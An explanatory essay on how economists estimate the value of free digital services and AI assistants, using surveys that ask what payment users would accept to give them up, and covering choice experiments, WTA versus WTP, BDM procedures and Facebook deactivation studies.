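# Measuring what people would accept to give up AI assistants, and what that says about AI's importance

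## What the question measures

Economists value free digital services, such as search engines and social networks, by asking users how much they would have to be paid to go without them for a while. Since late 2024, they have asked the same question about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Economists use the answers to estimate, in dollars, how much the assistants are worth to their users, most of whom pay little or nothing.

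*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), the main American study, asked users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a stated sum. Each user answered yes or no to a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Economists call this a choice experiment, a study that infers values from choices between options, here keeping the tools or giving them up for the sum.

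Someone who refuses $50 to go a month without AI would need more than $50, and someone who accepts would need $50 or less, so a single answer doesn't give an exact figure. Because the offers are assigned at random, the people offered $50 resemble the people offered $200, and the share who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve for the service.

Researchers summarise that curve with a median or a mean valuation, and the two can differ greatly. Take five users whose minimum sums are $0, $5, $10, $60 and $425. The median valuation, the sum at which half of users would quit, is $10. The mean is $100, mostly because of the fifth user. To get a mean from yes-or-no answers, researchers add up the share of users who would still refuse at each dollar of the offer. This total, the area under the demand curve, equals the average of the minimum sums. Researchers count sums only up to a cap,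 because a few people would refuse almost any offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set the cap at $500, their largest offer. In the five-user example, a cap of $200 would cut the mean from $100 to $55 and leave the median unchanged.

### Surplus, price and the sum needed to quit

The researchers want to measure consumer surplus, the amount of money a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) gives the example of a shopper who would have paid up to $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70, for a surplus of $30. The $100 is the shopper's willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to get or keep something.

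Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they now have. Which of the two to ask about depends on who holds the good. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, state the usual rule: WTP for a good the person lacks, WTA for one the person would have to part with. AI users already have their assistants, so the surveys ask for WTA. With a free service there is a practical reason as well. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, who ran auctions that paid people to leave Facebook, could hardly ask participants to bid for access they already had for nothing. (The choice matters, since people tend to demand more to part with a thing than they would pay to get it.)

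Suppose two people use the same assistant. One pays $20 a month for a subscription and would pay up to $50 rather than lose it, so her surplus is $30. The other uses the free version and would pay up to $15 if the company began to charge, so his surplus is $15. If each were offered money to quit for a month, the subscriber would need at least $30, because she would lose something worth $50 to her but save the $20 fee. The free user would need at least $15, because he would have no fee to save.

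Suppose a month of the service is worth *v* to a user and costs *p*. Staying gives the user *v* − *p* and leaving gives the payment *m*, so the user is indifferent when *m* = *v* − *p*. WTA is therefore already the surplus at the market price. *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the survey results over time, likewise says that respondents take the saved fee into account before they answer. An analyst who subtracts the fee from the stated sum is subtracting it a second time.

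This assumes that people who quit save the fee and take it into account. A subscriber who paid for the month last week saves nothing by stopping tomorrow and might reasonably ask for the full $50. A worker whose employer pays saves nothing either. In the March 2026 survey, 25.5% of respondents reported a paid subscription, and the questionnaire told them to include subscriptions their employer paid for. The valuation question does not mention fees and comes before the question about subscriptions. So for perhaps a quarter of the sample, the stated sum could be anywhere between the surplus and the full value of the service. The other respondents have no fee to save, so this problem does not affect their answers.

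A price of zero raises a puzzle of its own. If people use a free service until one more use is worth nothing to them, why is the service worth anything? Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *GDP-B*, a paper on how to bring free goods into the national accounts, answer that the value of the last unit and the value of the whole supply are different things. A user with unlimited questions keeps asking until the next one is not worth typing. Losing that last question costs nothing. Losing all of them costs a good deal. Their formal definition of WTA captures the all-or-nothing loss:

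*m* = *c*(*u*, *p*, 0) − *c*(*u*, *p*, *z*)

Here *c* is the least a household must spend on market goods, at prices *p*, to reach its present standard of living *u*. The first term is that cost without the free service, and the second is the cost with the amount *z* that the household now uses. The difference is the extra money the household would need to live equally well without the service. It is net of whatever users dislike about the service, so a person who resents the advertisements or worries about handing over data needs less money to give it up.

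### Why GDP misses free services

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. In the example above, GDP includes the subscriber's $20 but not her $30 of surplus. The free user's month adds nothing to GDP because its price is zero.

Many services fall between these cases. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers found that the median American user of video streaming, a category that included YouTube and Netflix, would have wanted $1,173 in 2017 to go without it for a year. Those who paid for a service spent about $120 to $240 a year, so the benefit missing from the national accounts was five to ten times the amount counted. They also point out that the information sector made up 4 to 5% of the American economy in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with how people spend their time.

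The advertising that funds free services enters GDP only indirectly, through the prices of the things advertised, and is a poor guide to what users gain. Advertisers pay for the number of people watching, so a programme that a small audience loves can earn less than one that a large audience half-watches. Some free goods, such as Wikipedia, carry no advertising.

GDP can even fall while people become better off, when a free good replaces one they used to buy. *GDP-B* illustrates this with an example about cameras and phones that draws on notes by the economist Hal Varian. Suppose devices last one year. In the first year, a buyer needs both a digital camera, which is worth $300 to her and costs $200, and a simple phone, which is worth $400 and costs $250. The next year, a smartphone does both jobs for $250.

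| | Camera and simple phone | Smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer | $700 | $700 |
| Spending, which GDP counts | $450 | $250 |
| Consumer surplus | $250 | $450 |

She takes the same pictures and makes the same calls. Measured GDP has fallen by $200, the price of the camera, and her surplus has risen by the same amount. The two changes are equal and opposite whatever the figures, as long as the smartphone costs what the simple phone did.

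Makers shipped 121 million digital cameras worldwide in 2010 and 24 million in 2016, while yearly smartphone sales rose from 297 million to 1.5 billion. People took about 350 billion photographs in 2010 and an estimated 2.5 trillion in 2017. Film photographs had cost up to 50 cents each to develop and print.

The example simplifies reality in two ways. Its buyer saves the $200, whereas most households would spend at least some of it on other things, which would hold up total GDP even as camera sales collapsed. Statisticians can also treat a better phone at the same price as a price cut, which raises real GDP. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began making such adjustments for smartphones in January 2018, a decade into the smartphone era; its British counterpart had started in 2011, and many countries still made none when Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote. So GDP need not fall when a free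 good replaces a paid one, but nothing in the accounts guarantees that it will rise when people become better off.

To see how large the missing benefit might be, researchers asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the smallest sum they would take to have their phone cameras sealed with tape for a month. A lottery picked some of the students to go through with it. The median was about €68 a month, while the cameras in leading phones cost $20 to $35 to manufacture. The estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from €34 to €137) and students don't represent the general public, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were well off.

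GDP is meant to measure production, and none of this makes it a bad measure of that. Simon Kuznets, who helped build the American national accounts, warned in 1934 against using them to infer a nation's welfare. *GDP-B* proposes a companion measure, also called GDP-B, that adds the benefits consumers get from free and new goods.

### Where the method came from

Surveys that put prices on unpriced things are much older than the internet. Carson and Hanemann trace them to Howard Bowen in 1943 and Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup in 1947, who wanted to value goods that no one can sell to individuals, such as a beautiful landscape or soil conservation. Paul Samuelson raised the standing objection in 1954, which is that when people share a good, each has a selfish reason to misstate what it is worth to them. Government agencies still needed numbers, so in the 1950s the US National Park Service hired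 a market research firm to find out what visitors wanted, and by 1958 the firm was asking what they would pay for a day in a park.

The method, by then called contingent valuation, had a major public test after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. According to Carson's *Contingent Valuation* (2012), a survey that he and others carried out for the state of Alaska estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. The lost recreation alone was estimated at $4 million. Exxon, which settled for roughly $3 billion, sponsored researchers who judged the method unreliable. The US government then convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which concluded in 1993 that good studies were "reliable enough to be the starting point" for assessing damages in court. By 2012, researchers had carried out thousands of contingent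 valuation studies in more than 130 countries.

Economists first estimated the internet's value without asking people about it. In a 2006 paper, Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow reasoned that being online mainly takes time, and they valued that time at users' wages. Corrigan and colleagues report that this method gave a consumer surplus of $2,500 to $3,800 per American household in 2004. Time spent is a natural measure of the value of entertainment, but it seems less suitable for a tool that people use to finish sooner. An assistant that reduces an hour's search to a minute's reading has become more valuable even though people spend less time using it.

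The direct question came back in a new form when online panels made it cheap to ask. *Measuring Welfare with Massive Online Choice Experiments* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) introduced the approach to a wide audience of economists, and the fuller study that followed in 2019 drew on about 65,000 responses across eight kinds of digital service. Because a single response could cost as little as 10 cents, the researchers could ask each person just one yes-or-no question and rely on the large number of responses. They could also pay one person to leave Facebook for a month and check that it happened, whereas environmental economists could not arrange an oil spill for one respondent and not another. The AI surveys use the same form of question but record only what respondents say they would do, without taking away their chatbots.

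### Two questions to keep apart

The survey question measures how much users gain from AI assistants now. It covers a particular month, the tools as they stand, and the benefit to the person answering. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that their total is not a full account of welfare. It leaves out the companies' profits, externalities (the gains or losses that one person's use of a good causes to others), and any change in the pace of scientific discovery.

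People who ask how far AI will change the world usually mean transformative impact, which is change in the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, however it reaches people. It might reach people who never use a chatbot, through a medicine, a lost job or a cheaper house. The survey, however, excludes anyone who has never used generative AI, because the questionnaire ends for them at the second question.

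## Deciding what is taken away, from whom and for how long

The price someone names for going without a service depends on what they could use instead and how long they would go without it. A commuter would want less money to give up one bus route than the whole network, and less for a day than for a winter. Researchers therefore have to specify what is lost, by whom and for how long before they ask about money. In the AI surveys, one person loses every AI tool for a month. Other terms would have produced different values, and studies of older digital services give some idea of how different they might have been.

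### Eight kinds of service, each lost for a year

In the summers of 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google Surveys, which put short questions to internet users, to ask Americans whether they would give up an entire category of online service for a year in exchange for money. Someone who gave up search engines, for example, would lose Google, Bing and all the others. The researchers tried between 6 and 15 sums for each of eight categories and collected about 500 answers per sum in each year. The choices were hypothetical.

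| Category | Median for a year, 2016 | Median for a year, 2017 | 95% confidence interval, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| E-commerce | $634 | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 | $240 to $432 |
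| Music | $140 | $168 | $129 to $217 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 | $114 to $210 |

The 2017 median for search engines is more than a hundred times the median for messaging. All eight medians rose from 2016 to 2017, although the confidence intervals for the two years overlap in every category.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why people value search, email and maps so highly. Many people need these services for their jobs, and the question was about losing the whole category, so they couldn't switch to a similar service. The second reason can't fully explain the result, because people were also asked about losing all messaging and all music, which they valued less. Some categories are probably easier to replace with others. A person without messaging apps can still send an email or make a phone call, but it is hard to think of a substitute for a search engine.

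The order of the services is more reliable than the dollar amounts. To check their results, the researchers showed people lists that mixed losing a service for a year with earning less money for a year, and asked them to pick the best and worst options. The resulting values correlate strongly with those from the yes-or-no surveys (0.91) but are far lower. Losing all search engines came out as equivalent to losing between $500 and $1,000 of income, compared with $17,530 in the yes-or-no surveys. People minded losing the whole internet less than losing $5,000 of income. The researchers explain that this technique measures something closer to WTP, which is typically lower than WTA.

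### One product or the whole category

A person who loses one product can often use a rival, so a single product should be worth less than its category. A 2017 experiment in the Netherlands seems at first to contradict this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 426 participants in a university laboratory between €1 and €500 to give up each of eight apps for a month. One participant in fifty might have to carry out one of these choices. For apps with a login, the researchers would change the password to a random code, keep it in a sealed envelope, and check the usage statistics on the participant's phone.

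| App | Median for a month | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | €535.73 | €269.91 to €1,141.42 |
| Facebook | €96.80 | €69.54 to €136.68 |
| Maps (all providers) | €59.16 | €45.17 to €78.31 |
| Instagram | €6.79 | €2.53 to €16.22 |
| Snapchat | €2.17 | €0.41 to €8.81 |
| LinkedIn | €1.52 | €0.30 to €5.84 |
| Skype | €0.18 | €0.01 to €2.58 |
| Twitter | €0.00 | €0.00 to €0.49 |

The WhatsApp figure is higher than the largest offer, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, and its confidence interval is very wide. Still, the difference from the American survey is large. The median respondent in that survey would give up *all* messaging for a year for $155, or about $13 a month, while the Dutch participants wanted roughly forty times as much per month to give up one messaging app.

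Losing every messaging app must be at least as bad for any one person as losing WhatsApp alone, so the two results can both be right only because they come from different people in different places. Another difference is that the Dutch choices could be carried out, whereas the American ones were hypothetical. The Dutch participants said they ran their friendships, group projects and jobs through WhatsApp, and one said, "Without it, I can do nothing." In the best-and-worst exercise used to check the American surveys, WhatsApp came last of all the options, below Uber and LinkedIn.

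Skype makes a better comparison, because the same participants valued it in the same session. It is also a way of reaching people, and 71% of the participants used it, yet most would have given it up for €1. The researchers think this was because other services offered much the same video calls and because people didn't use Skype often. WhatsApp differed because its users had no other service to switch to. This fits an earlier experiment in which American Facebook users who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less money to leave Facebook.

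People usually want more to give up a whole category than to give up one product in it, and search engines fit this pattern. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that paid some Google users to try Bing. An article on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, gives the median payment implied by the study's model as $3.06 for two weeks. Spread evenly over the year, the $17,530 for all search engines comes to about $674 for two weeks, some 220 times as much. If the true yearly figure is nearer the $500 to $1,000 from the best-and-worst exercise, people would still want 6 to 13 times as much to give up all search engines as to give up Google.

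The same experiment suggests that people can misjudge how much they would miss a product. When the researchers offered $10 to use Bing for a short time, 58% of Google users switched, according to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, and a third of those kept using Bing after the payments ended. Many said they had got used to it or that it was better than they had expected. So the price people ask for giving up a product partly reflects what they believe about rivals they have never tried.

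It matters a lot whether a study asks people to give up one AI assistant or all of them, because several companies offer similar ones. Suppose a user would want $3 to give up ChatGPT if she could keep Gemini, $3 to give up Gemini if she could keep ChatGPT, and $40 to give up both. The two single-product values add up to $6, far less than the $40 she would want for losing both. A researcher who wants to value AI assistants as a whole therefore has to ask about giving up all of them at once.

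Brynjolfsson and colleagues meant to do this, but the wording leaves some doubt. The question refers to "all AI tools" in the text of their AI paper but "any AI tool" in the questionnaire at the back, and the Stanford tracker uses both versions. Most people would probably take "give up access to any AI tool" to mean all of them, but some could take it to mean any one of them and name the price of a single product they can easily replace.

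Comparing people who use one AI product with those who use several partly checks this. The average respondent in March 2026 used 2.6 AI products. If many had thought they were giving up only one, those with several should have accepted more readily, because they had a replacement. After allowing for how often people used AI and what they used it for, the researchers found no such difference. That is mildly reassuring, though a mixture of the two readings could also produce this result. They also found no significant difference between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user.

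It is also unclear which AI products respondents would be giving up. The valuation question names ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, but people also use generative AI in search results, customer-service chats and the software on their phones. A respondent who expects to keep the AI answers at the top of a search page has a good replacement for many chatbot questions and may settle for a small payment. One who expects to lose those as well should want more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that respondents may overlook this embedded AI, so their estimate may be too low. As AI spreads into more products, respondents who read the question broadly will expect to lose more, while those who read it narrowly will expect to keep more substitutes. A new survey could avoid the problem by telling respondents whether they would keep AI search summaries and the assistant on their phone.

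### Water, diamonds and the last question of the month

The eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith observed that water is useful but cheap, while diamonds are nearly useless but expensive. The usual explanation is that price follows marginal value, the value of one more unit. Water is so plentiful that another litre might go on the lawn, while diamonds are scarce enough that someone will pay a lot for one more. The total value of water is still enormous, as anyone who had to give up all of it would discover.

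Free assistants work the same way. Suppose a user asks 100 questions a month. The first is worth $1 to her, and the value falls steadily until the hundredth is worth nothing. Together they are worth $50, the area of a triangle (half of 100 times $1), and all of it is surplus because she pays nothing. If the company cut her to 90 questions, she would lose the ten least valuable ones, worth about 50 cents altogether.

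Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A study that takes away a whole category measures something like the $50. A study that takes away one of several similar chatbots, lowers a usage limit or sends people back to last year's model measures something much closer to the 50 cents. Users may therefore value assistants highly and still be unwilling to pay much for the next improvement.

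Circumstances also change the total. In their appendix on the Dutch experiment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a bottle of water is worth more to a thirsty person in a desert than to someone relaxing in a kitchen. The pandemic lockdowns changed the alternatives people had across whole countries. Coyle and Nguyen used this change to study how the relative values of free digital products, free alternatives such as parks and paid ones such as newspapers shifted, surveying three samples over twelve months.

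### Users or everyone, one at a time or all at once

The eight-category surveys sampled internet users, some of whom would not have used a given service. Anyone who never streams music should accept any payment to stop, so non-users lower the median. If they make up more than half the sample, the median falls to zero, however much users value the service. This happened with Twitter in the Dutch laboratory, where only 33% of participants used it. The researchers advise using medians only for goods that at least half the population uses, or sampling only users.

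The AI surveys take the second approach, so their medians describe users rather than Americans in general. The difference is large. The March 2026 estimates assume that 56% of adults under 65 use generative AI. If the other 44% would go without it for no payment, the median adult values it less than almost nine in ten users do, and probably at close to zero. Comparing a median for AI users with a median for all internet users therefore means comparing different groups of people as well as different services.

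The surveys also ask each person to imagine being the only one to quit. For a service that connects people, this can greatly increase the payment they ask for. A Dutch student who left WhatsApp alone would lose touch with a group that carried on without her, but she might hardly mind if the whole group moved to another app together. Sunstein (2026), in the *World Happiness Report*, concludes that many people use social media because other people do. A chatbot's value depends less on who else uses it, although a worker might fear falling behind colleagues who still have theirs. Quitting alone can also make the loss smaller, because a person without AI can ask a friend who still has it to look something up. Adding up the payments people would accept to quit alone therefore does not measure the loss if everyone gave up AI together.

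### A month or a year

Researchers usually report values per year but find it easier to ask about a month. The obvious way to convert is to multiply by twelve, which assumes that every month without the service is equally hard.

Evidence from Facebook suggests that the price people ask isn't proportional to the time they give up. In their 2019 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median price for two weeks without Facebook was 2.7 times the price for one week, and the price for a month was 4.5 times. At a constant weekly rate, the multiples would have been 2 and about 4.3. The second week appears to be harder than the first, but the rest of the month adds less per week than either. In a footnote to *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that hypothetical choices put the price for a year at about ten times the price for a month, but they multiply by twelve for simplicity.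 They could not easily check the ratio with real payments, because someone paid to stay off Facebook for a year could open a new account.

In the AI paper, by contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that people might require more than twelve monthly payments to give up AI for a year. They asked only about a month, so they have no data on this. A year could require less than that, because people who know they must manage for a year have a reason to find new habits and other tools, which makes the later months easier. On the other hand, many tasks can wait a month but not a year. Someone who gives up AI for March can leave a job application or a difficult spreadsheet until April. AI tools also improve quickly, so a person who quits for a year misses whatever companies release in the meantime. This matters less for a service that stays much the same.

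Multiplying a monthly value by ten instead of twelve lowers the yearly figure by a sixth, and multiplying by fifteen raises it by a quarter. Until someone asks AI users about both a month and a year, a yearly value for AI is better read as twelve times a monthly value than as the amount users would accept to go without it for a year.

The month people are asked to give up may also matter. In the AI question, the loss starts "tomorrow morning", so respondents can't prepare for it. The surveys took place in July 2025, March 2026 and July 2026, and a student or teacher probably has less use for an assistant in the four weeks after a July survey than in the four weeks after a March one. It is therefore safer to compare the two July surveys with each other. Researchers in the Dutch study of phone cameras avoided a similar problem by letting participants wait until January, so that nobody had to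 go through the holidays without taking pictures.

### Private use or work as well

The AI question does not separate work from private life. In March 2026, 48.6% of respondents used generative AI for their jobs, and respondents estimated that it supported about 20% of their work on average (median 10%). Among people who were otherwise similar, including in how often they used AI, the median monthly value was $9.10 higher for those who used it at work, a sizeable difference given that the median for all users was about $11. Work use may not be the cause, since people who use AI at work may differ from others in ways that the survey didn't record.

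Work use is hard to value this way because the worker receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an AI assistant saves an analyst ten hours a month. If she had to finish the same work without it, she would want to be paid for ten extra hours. If her employer would accept less work at the same salary, she would lose almost nothing and might give up the assistant for $10, while the employer would lose ten hours of output. The assistant is equally productive in both cases, but her answer depends on who would bear the loss, which the survey doesn't specify.

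Some employees couldn't accept an offer of money to give up AI. A call-centre worker whose company has put AI into its customer system can't switch it off for a month in exchange for $100 from a researcher. She might refuse because she could lose her job, or she might ignore the work system and answer only about the chatbot on her phone. In the first case, a high price would partly measure how much she values her job.

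Surveys can avoid this problem by asking people to compare jobs. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports on a November 2025 survey that asked workers about extensive AI training from their employer. Workers who already had it wanted on average 24.2% more salary to take an identical job without it. Those who lacked it would have given up 11.4% of their salary to get it. Because the two jobs are otherwise the same, respondents don't have to wonder whether they would be fired.

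On a $60,000 salary, 24.2% is about $1,210 a month, nearly ten times the average monthly value that users put on AI tools in March 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because training can be useful for the rest of a career, a change of job lasts longer than a month, and people who care about AI training may have sought out employers that offer it. A similar question about the same job with and without an AI assistant would show more clearly what AI at work is worth to employees.

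Researchers could also ask people to give up AI at home but keep it at work. They would then have to specify whether participants could use their work assistant for personal tasks, such as planning dinner.

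## Asking for a price, and making the choice real

Once researchers have decided what users would lose and for how long, they have to decide how to ask for a price. They can ask what people would pay to keep a service or what they would accept to give it up, and either let people name a sum or have them say yes or no to one. They can also carry out some of the choices or leave them all hypothetical. Economists have used most combinations of these methods to value Facebook, and their median values for a month of access range from $1 to about $100.

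### Paying to keep or being paid to quit

In textbook theory it hardly matters whether a study asks for WTP or WTA. The two sums differ because paying leaves a person slightly poorer and accepting money leaves a person slightly richer, and a small change in wealth shouldn't do much to how highly anyone values a chatbot. Robert Willig (1976), in *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology*, worked out how small the gap should be. For an ordinary good it is roughly

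WTA − WTP ≈ *η* × *A*² / *M*

Here *A* is the consumer surplus, *M* is the person's income, and *η* is the income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for the good rises when income rises by 1%. Suppose an assistant is worth $500 a year to someone who earns $50,000, and *η* is 1. The formula gives a gap of $5, so she would pay about $497.50 to keep the assistant and want about $502.50 to give it up.

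Willig analyzed price changes. When people lose a free service altogether, substitutes matter too, as Hanemann (1991) showed in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. His version of the result divides *η* by a measure of how easily other things can replace the lost good. The two sums stay close if money buys a decent replacement, but if nothing replaces the good, the gap has no upper limit, because a person can't pay more than she has but may refuse any sum to part with it. In the example, an assistant so hard to replace that the measure is only 0.1 would have a gap of $50 instead of $5, though $50 is still only 10% of its value.

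Measured gaps are much wider. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies and found that WTA was on average about seven times WTP. The ratio was highest for goods without a market, lower for ordinary private goods and lowest in experiments with forms of money. Experiments with real payments produced much the same ratios as hypothetical ones, so careless answers to hypothetical questions can't be the whole explanation. A free AI assistant is a private good, but most users have never had to buy one, so its ratio is hard to predict.

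The gap is very large for Facebook. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) describes a pilot survey of 439 Facebook users in April 2018 and a larger survey of a nationally representative American sample. In both, he randomly split people into two groups. He asked one group for the most they would pay for a month of Facebook, and the other for the least they would accept to stop using it for a month.

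| Facebook users | Median WTP | Mean WTP | Median WTA | Mean WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot survey | $1 | $7.38 | $59 | $74.99 |
| National survey | $5 | $17.58 | $99 | $95.54 |

Sunstein calls this a "super endowment effect". The ordinary endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In many experiments, people ask about twice as much for a coffee mug they have just received as they would have paid for it. Psychologists often attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. But it isn't obvious why the effect should be twentyfold for a Facebook account when it is twofold for a mug.

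Part of the explanation may be that many WTP answers were protests. In the pilot, 46% of users said they would pay nothing, although people spend hours a week on the site. Facebook had always been free for them, and Sunstein suspects that many were objecting to being charged for it. A sense of entitlement can also inflate WTA, since users who regard free access as their property may hold out for a good price to give it up. In *Valuing Facebook* (2019), an earlier account of the national survey, Sunstein warns that high WTA answers may be protests too. He also points out that a question about paying, unlike one about accepting money, reminds people of what else they could buy.

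The WTA answers in the national survey also look suspicious because they barely differ between platforms. Sunstein asked about nine platforms, and the median WTA among users was between $88 and $100 for every one. LinkedIn and Facebook were both at $99, and WhatsApp and Pinterest were both at $100. In the Dutch laboratory, where the choices could be carried out, the medians ranged from nothing for Twitter to more than €500 for WhatsApp. Some of that spread came from including non-users, but it is hard to believe that nine such different services are worth nearly the same to their users. Many of Sunstein's respondents may have named a round sum that felt like decent pay for a month's inconvenience.

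There is a similar gap for personal data. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would want $80 to allow access to it. The effect also appears outside surveys. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, found in a field experiment that how much people valued their privacy depended markedly on whether they could earn money by disclosing information or had to pay to protect it.

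The main argument for WTA is still that AI users already have their assistants. WTP also depends on what people can afford, so a student and a banker who would miss an assistant equally could give very different answers. The argument for WTP is that budgets limit people's answers, since nobody can sensibly promise to pay more than they have. The Arrow–Solow panel recommended WTP for damage claims because it was the more conservative measure. *Willingness To Pay* (Sunstein, 2025) stresses that neither measure works well when people have no experience of the choice. Few regular AI users have tried a month without AI.

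WTA is therefore the better match for the AI question, but if a study reports only WTA, readers can't tell how much of the figure comes from the service and how much from the way people respond to offers for their possessions. Researchers could easily ask a random half of the sample for WTP. If the median WTA were $11 and the median WTP $8, the choice of measure would hardly matter, but if the median WTP were 50 cents, any total based on the $11 would need a warning.

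### Why a truthful answer pays

Suppose a user would give up AI for a month for $40 or more. If a researcher promises to pay whatever the user asks, the user has an incentive to ask for more, such as $60. Economists have several ways to avoid this, all of which keep the amount people ask for from setting the amount they are paid.

The simplest format is the single yes-or-no offer that the AI surveys use. Suppose the month is worth $40 to the user. If she refuses $50 in the hope of a better offer, she gets no other offer and loses the chance to gain $10. If she accepts $30, she may have to quit for less than the month is worth to her. The format is easy to understand and resembles shopping, where the price is on the label, but the researcher needs hundreds or thousands of people to draw the curve.

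A price list gets more information from each person. The user sees a column of offers, say $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $200, and accepts or refuses each one. The researcher then picks one row at random and carries out the choice made there. A user who refuses $30 and accepts $40 has revealed her minimum to within $10. However, people can take the list as a hint about what a reasonable answer is, and they tend to switch from refusing to accepting near the middle. Some switch back and forth, which is inconsistent with preferring more money to less.

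In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a procedure, which economists call BDM, that produces an exact figure. The user names the smallest sum she would take. The researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is at least as high as her figure, she quits and receives the drawn price, not the figure she named. If it is lower, she keeps the service and gets nothing. The table shows what happens to the user whose true minimum is $40 if she tells the truth, asks for too much or asks for too little.

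| Price drawn | She asks for $40 | She asks for $60 | She asks for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Keeps AI | Keeps AI | Keeps AI |
| $30 | Keeps AI | Keeps AI | Quits for $30 and is $10 worse off |
| $50 | Quits for $50 and is $10 better off | Keeps AI and misses the $10 gain | Quits for $50 and is $10 better off |
| $80 | Quits for $80 and is $40 better off | Quits for $80 and is $40 better off | Quits for $80 and is $40 better off |

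Asking for $60 never gets her a higher price and makes her miss the deals between $40 and $60, all of which she would have liked. Asking for $20 only adds deals between $20 and $40, all of which she would regret. So $40 is her best answer whatever price comes up. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of how people value AI-generated text, explains that this is true whether or not she likes taking risks.

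The reward for getting the answer right is small, though. If every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely, an answer that is wrong by *e* dollars costs the user *e*²/200 dollars on average. A mistake of $20 costs $2, and a mistake of $5 costs about 12 cents. If the researcher carries out only one choice in 200, the $20 mistake costs one cent. A user who finds the rules confusing loses almost nothing by naming the first number she thinks of, so researchers who use BDM spend much of their effort on instructions and practice questions.

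BDM works for buying as well as selling, and for small sums. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) used it to measure what people would accept for their data from X, with prices drawn between $0.25 and $1.75. The Dutch students with tape over their phone cameras had also gone through a BDM lottery. But economists who tested several methods before a large Facebook survey in 13 countries chose the single yes-or-no offer because it worked best.

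An auction replaces the random price with other people's bids. In a second-price auction to *sell* something, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose the user with the $40 minimum faces a rival who bids $55. If she bids $40, she gives up the assistant and receives $55. Bidding $50 would get her the same $55, but bidding $60 would lose her the deal. As in BDM, her bid affects whether she sells but not how much she receives if she does.

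People who value AI assistants highly, however, have little reason to bid carefully in an auction. A user who would give up her assistant for $500 can bid $5,000 with no practical consequence for herself, because in any sizable group somebody is sure to bid less than either amount. But her bid can raise the mean a great deal.

### Facebook for real money

*GDP-B* reports the most influential consequential experiment, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran in the summers of 2016 and 2017. They recruited American adults through a commercial survey panel, with quotas for age, gender and region, and later weighted the answers by education and income. Participants first saw a list of 14 online services, one of which did not exist, and ticked those they had used in the past year. The researchers excluded anyone who ticked the fake service or hadn't used Facebook, which left 2,885 people.

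Each of them chose once between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum. The researchers assigned the sums at random from twelve amounts: $1, every multiple of $10 from $10 to $100, and $1,000. At least 200 people saw each amount. Before choosing, participants learned that the researchers would pick one in every 200 of them and carry out that person's choice. They also learned how the researchers would check. At the time, Facebook users could see when a friend had last logged in, and the researchers used this to monitor the selected participants for 30 days.

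The researchers then fitted a curve relating the share who kept Facebook to the logarithm of the offer. The curve crosses 50% at $42.17, the median valuation of a month of Facebook (95% confidence interval: $32.53 to $54.47). More than a fifth of participants refused even $1,000.

Picking one person in 200 from a sample of this size means carrying out about 14 choices. That made the experiment cheap, and in theory it didn't distort the answers, because a truthful choice is best whenever it has any chance of counting. In practice, a person who turns down a 1-in-200 chance of $1,000 gives up about $5 in expected value. Some of those refusals may have come from people who didn't want to think about the choice or didn't believe a survey company would pay, but such refusals hardly affect the median.

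Corrigan and colleagues made the stakes more real. In their first auction, 122 Facebook users at a small American college, in groups of 10 to 12, bid the payment they would need to deactivate their accounts for an hour, a day, three days and a week. They had practised by selling a pen and a pocket calculator. The researchers picked one of the four periods at random, and the lowest bidder in each group had to deactivate their account for that long and show the settings page that recorded it. Ten of the eleven winners did so.

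| Time without Facebook | Median bid | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $1.00 | $1.84 |
| One day | $3.00 | $6.01 |
| Three days | $6.00 | $15.73 |
| One week | $15.00 | $38.83 |

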